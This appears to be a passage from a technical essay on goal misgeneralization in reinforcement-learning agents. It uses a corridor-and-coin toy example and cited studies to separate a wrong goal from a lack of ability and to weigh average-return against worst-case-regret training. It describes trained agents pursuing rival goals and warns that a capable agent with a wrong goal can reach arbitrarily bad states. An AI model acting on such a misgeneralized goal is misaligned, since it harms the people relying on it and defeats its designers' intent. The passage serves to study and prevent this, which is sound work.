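A few runs are enough to tell a wrong goal from a lack of ability if the rival goal is named in advance. B opens room 10 five times in a row with probability 1 in 100,000. Checking many rival goals takes more runs, for the same reason that choosing among many predictors takes more data. If an investigator lists G possible goals in advance, each of which picks one room per level, the probability that B matches any of them on all n levels is at most G/10^n. For a million goals and ten levels, this bound is 1 in 10,000. But if the list contains every possible rule for choosing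 a room, some rule always matches, so a match can't distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of ability.

Armstrong and colleagues try to generate candidate reward functions automatically. Their algorithm explored 50 CoinRun test levels without receiving rewards and produced two reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by comparing two images. An agent trained on the chosen function got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent. The algorithm is proprietary, and its developers work for the company behind it. They report results only for CoinRun, where the rival goal was already known.

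### Is the difference only a matter of degree?

One could object that there is no sharp line between goals and abilities. Suppose that, when no lamp is lit, a policy opens room 10 with probability q and otherwise opens a room at random. This policy is A at q = 1 and B at q = 0. Its target error is 0.9 for every q, but its error on "open room 10" is 0.9·(1 − q), which falls from 0.9 to 0 as q rises from 0 to 1.

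Trained agents do fall between the extremes. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, where shields give no reward but protect against attack. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place it in the middle of a spectrum between "prefer shields when monsters are present" and "always prefer shields".

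Brown and Young (2026) measured such preferences in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They then had each agent choose between every pair of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair, and fitted one score per object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often for 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fit, although nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second. These agents had a goal in the sense that a ranking of objects predicted their behaviour, but the ranking reflected a blend of features.

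The formal definitions also require someone to decide what separates a wrong goal from a lack of ability. A version of B that chooses its room from the pattern of bricks on the wall behaves exactly like an agent whose goal is to open the room that the bricks indicate. Only a restriction on what counts as a goal can keep it from being classed as an agent with a wrong goal. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define an agent as goal misgeneralizing if it is optimal for the training objective on the training distributions, but on new distributions it does very poorly on that objective and is optimal for a different one. Read literally, this definition includes B, because every policy is optimal for an objective that values all outcomes equally. The "little tuning" of Shah and colleagues is also a matter of degree, because someone has to decide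 how many examples count as a little.

The objection is right that there is no sharp boundary between a wrong goal and a lack of ability. But the bound is 0.9 for every q, so it can't show where a failure lies between the two. That requires a second measurement, such as the error on a specific rival goal.

### Guarantees for every reward at once

One way to avoid naming rival goals is to require the learned policy to match the intended policy's distribution over whole runs, not just to have a small error. Let P be the distribution of whole runs at deployment under the intended policy, and Q the distribution under the learned policy. For any reward whose total over a run lies between 0 and 1, the expected totals under P and Q differ by at most ½ d_1(P, Q), half the total variation distance. This bound is tight, because it is reached by a reward whose total equals 1 on the event whose probability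 differs most between P and Q, and 0 otherwise. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) uses this equivalence to treat imitation as learning a distribution over whole runs. A policy that matches the distribution closely cannot do much worse than the intended policy on any bounded reward, including rewards nobody has thought of.

In the corridor, a run consists of the coin's room and the room opened. A and B are both at distance 0.9 from the intended policy, so a large distance doesn't separate them either, but individual rewards do. If opening room 10 earns 1, the intended policy averages 0.1, A averages 1 and B averages 0.1. The run must include the coin's position, because without it B would match the intended policy exactly, since both open each room 10% of the time.

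The guarantee has to hold for deployment runs, but a learner can usually check only training runs. Foster and colleagues' horizon-free result bounds the distance between a policy's runs and the demonstrator's when the policy acts in the environment that supplied the demonstrations. In the corridor, the three policies produce identical runs in training, so this distance is 0. Reweighting cannot extend the guarantee to deployment because overlap fails, meaning that some deployment runs have zero probability in training.

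### Formal results about goals under shift

Friedl and colleagues prove a lemma about goals that parallels the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies on every training distribution. For example, an environment is ambiguous between "open the coin's room" and "open room 10" if the coin never leaves room 10. If the training method may return any agent that is optimal in training, and the two objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, then the method may return an agent whose goal misgeneralizes. The lemma does not give a probability that this will happen.

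Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent with low regret (shortfall from the best possible policy) under a large set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Low regret is thus evidence of knowledge, but Friedl and colleagues note that the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a causal model describes an agent's behaviour and bounds what one can infer from that behaviour about the agent's choices in new environments. According to Friedl and colleagues, that paper's analysis of wrong goals covers only those that stay correlated with the true objective under the shift.

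*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives quantitative guarantees. The paper calls a level distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the rival goal can fall short on the true goal by more than C, where returns lie between 0 and 1. They assume that a share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels are distinguishing, and that on all other levels pursuing the rival goal is also optimal for the true one. Their first theorem shows that if training maximises average return to within a tolerance ε, and α is at most ε, then some policy within that tolerance pursues the rival goal perfectly at deployment and falls short on the true goal by more than βC.

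Suppose that in the corridor the coin is in a random room in 2% of training levels. Policy A is then wrong on 1.8% of training levels, so training that tolerates 1.8% error may return it, and Policy A will be wrong on 90% of deployment levels. Importance weights give the same figure, because a level with the coin in room 3 is 50 times as likely at deployment as in training, and 50 × 1.8% is 90%. To guarantee at most 10% error at deployment this way, the training error must be at most 0.2%.

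The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case, so training minimises the largest regret an adversary can cause by choosing the levels.

1. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy plays every level optimally, and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under every distribution of levels.
3. The deployment distribution is one of these, so the policy's return there is within ε of the best possible.

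The theorem contains no divergence and no λ, and it can be applied without naming the rival goal. It does require an adversary that can generate every level that could occur at deployment, and a reward that is correct in each one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present the result as protection against goal misgeneralization. The same proof also rules out lost ability (this too is an inference), because in the corridor with all lamps off, A's worst-case regret is 1 and B's is 0.9. Like a small error bound, the guarantee limits both failures but can't be used to tell them apart. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy robust to every possible shift must have nearly minimal worst-case regret.

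They tested both objectives in three grid worlds, including a maze in which the cheese is usually in one corner. In two of the worlds, average-return training produced agents that pursued the rival goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. In the third, the threshold was about 1%. The worst-case methods worked with rarer distinguishing levels, because their adversaries found those levels and replayed them more often. The strongest adversary, which could compute the best achievable return on each level exactly, prevented the failure at every positive share tested, down to 1 in 100,000. In practice the best return has to be estimated, and in the third world, where agents collect keys to open chests, the same adversary with estimated returns did worse than average-return training. With no distinguishing levels, an adversary could prevent the failure only if it could create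 some itself.

### Averages and rare, severe errors

An error rate gives every mistake the same weight, so it can hide much of the difference between the two failures. Suppose that in 999 of every 1,000 deployment levels, the coin is in room 10 and its lamp is lit. In the remaining level, the coin is in another room, the lamps are off, and room 10 opens onto a drop that destroys the robot. Over a million levels, A makes 1,000 errors and B makes about 900. But A falls 1,000 times and B about 100 times, because B chooses room 10 only one time in ten when the lamps are off.

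A valid bound of 0.1% on the error rate applies to both policies. If a fall is as bad as losing 10,000 coins, that bound only limits the average loss to 10 coins per level, far more than the robot can gain. In the sphere experiment, following the misleading partner led to large negative rewards, whereas doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. Langosco and colleagues argue that this pattern should be expected in general, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incapable one can cause only accidents.

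Ruling out rare errors by testing takes many trials. If no fall occurs in n independent deployment levels, the rate of falls is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million levels without a fall. A bound on worst-case regret applies to every level, however rare. If worst-case regret is at most 1 coin and a fall reduces the reward by 10,000 coins, the probability of a fall is at most 1 in 10,000 on any level. However, Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that reward functions may be wrong on rare levels. If the designers never thought of the drop, the reward has no penalty for falling, and the bound doesn't limit falls.
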